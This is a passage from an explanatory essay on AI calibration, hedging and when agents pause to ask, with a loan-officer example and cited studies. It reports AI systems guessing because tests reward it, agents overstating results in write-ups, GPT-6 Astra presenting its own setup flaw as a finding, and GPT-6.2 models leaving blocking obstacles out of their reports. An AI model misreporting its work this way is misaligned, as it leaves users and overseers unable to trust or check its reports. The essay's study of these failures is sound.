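The assistant should then answer confidently when p is above about 89%, hedge when it is between 33% and 89%, and decline when it is below 33%. Raising the penalty for a confident mistake, as one would for medical advice, widens the range in which it should hedge. These thresholds help only if the assistant can estimate p, and training often does little to reward good estimates.

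*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models guess when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on a test of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
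| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right, when it answered | 24% | 46% |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank o4-mini slightly above the other model, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Both models are now old, but the scoring rule that rewards guessing is still common.

More recent models still overstate what they have achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a subtler error. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra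 reported this as an important finding about those models instead of a flaw in its own setup. A single confidence figure on its report would not have revealed the mistake, because Astra had misunderstood what went wrong.

First-person expressions of doubt can reduce over-reliance. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. Participants' own answers were more often correct when the engine began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Participants still accepted some of the engine's wrong answers.

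Most answers include no phrase expressing doubt, so people judge their reliability by other signs. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A language model can therefore contain useful information about its own reliability that its usual wording doesn't convey.

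Hedging every answer would waste that information. If the assistant writes "I may be wrong" in all 100 of its answers to the officer, she can't tell which ten to check, and the phrase becomes another general warning that people ignore.

### When agents stop to ask

An agent carries out a task in many steps, so a doubt it doesn't raise can affect every later step. Suppose the officer asks an agent to update the interest rates in 300 loan files, and it finds two rate tables with different dates. A question would take her a minute to answer. If the agent guesses wrong, she may have to correct 300 files, so even a small chance of error justifies asking. But if both tables contain the same rates, her answer can't change the result, so the agent should carry on.

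OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user before consequential decisions. Anthropic's constitution likewise says that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. For smaller doubts, it suggests that Claude ask its question and keep working on something else, or make a choice that is easy to reverse.

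Usage data suggest that agents' questions are already an important check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Some of those questions were probably unnecessary, and the data don't include times when the agent should have asked but didn't. The count of interruptions also leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice.

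An agent that neither asks about a problem nor reports it leaves the user worse informed than one that simply fails. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that these models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If an agent updating rates in 300 loan files can't open 12 of them and reports only that it has updated the rates, the loan officer has no reason to look for the 12.

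OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. The Model Spec already required the assistant to be forthright about its actions and anything that would surprise a reasonable user. Training had evidently not made the models follow that rule reliably, so people who use them without the added instructions may see more omissions. A bank could have ordinary software count the updated files and compare the total with 300, which would catch the missing 12 even if the agent didn't mention them.
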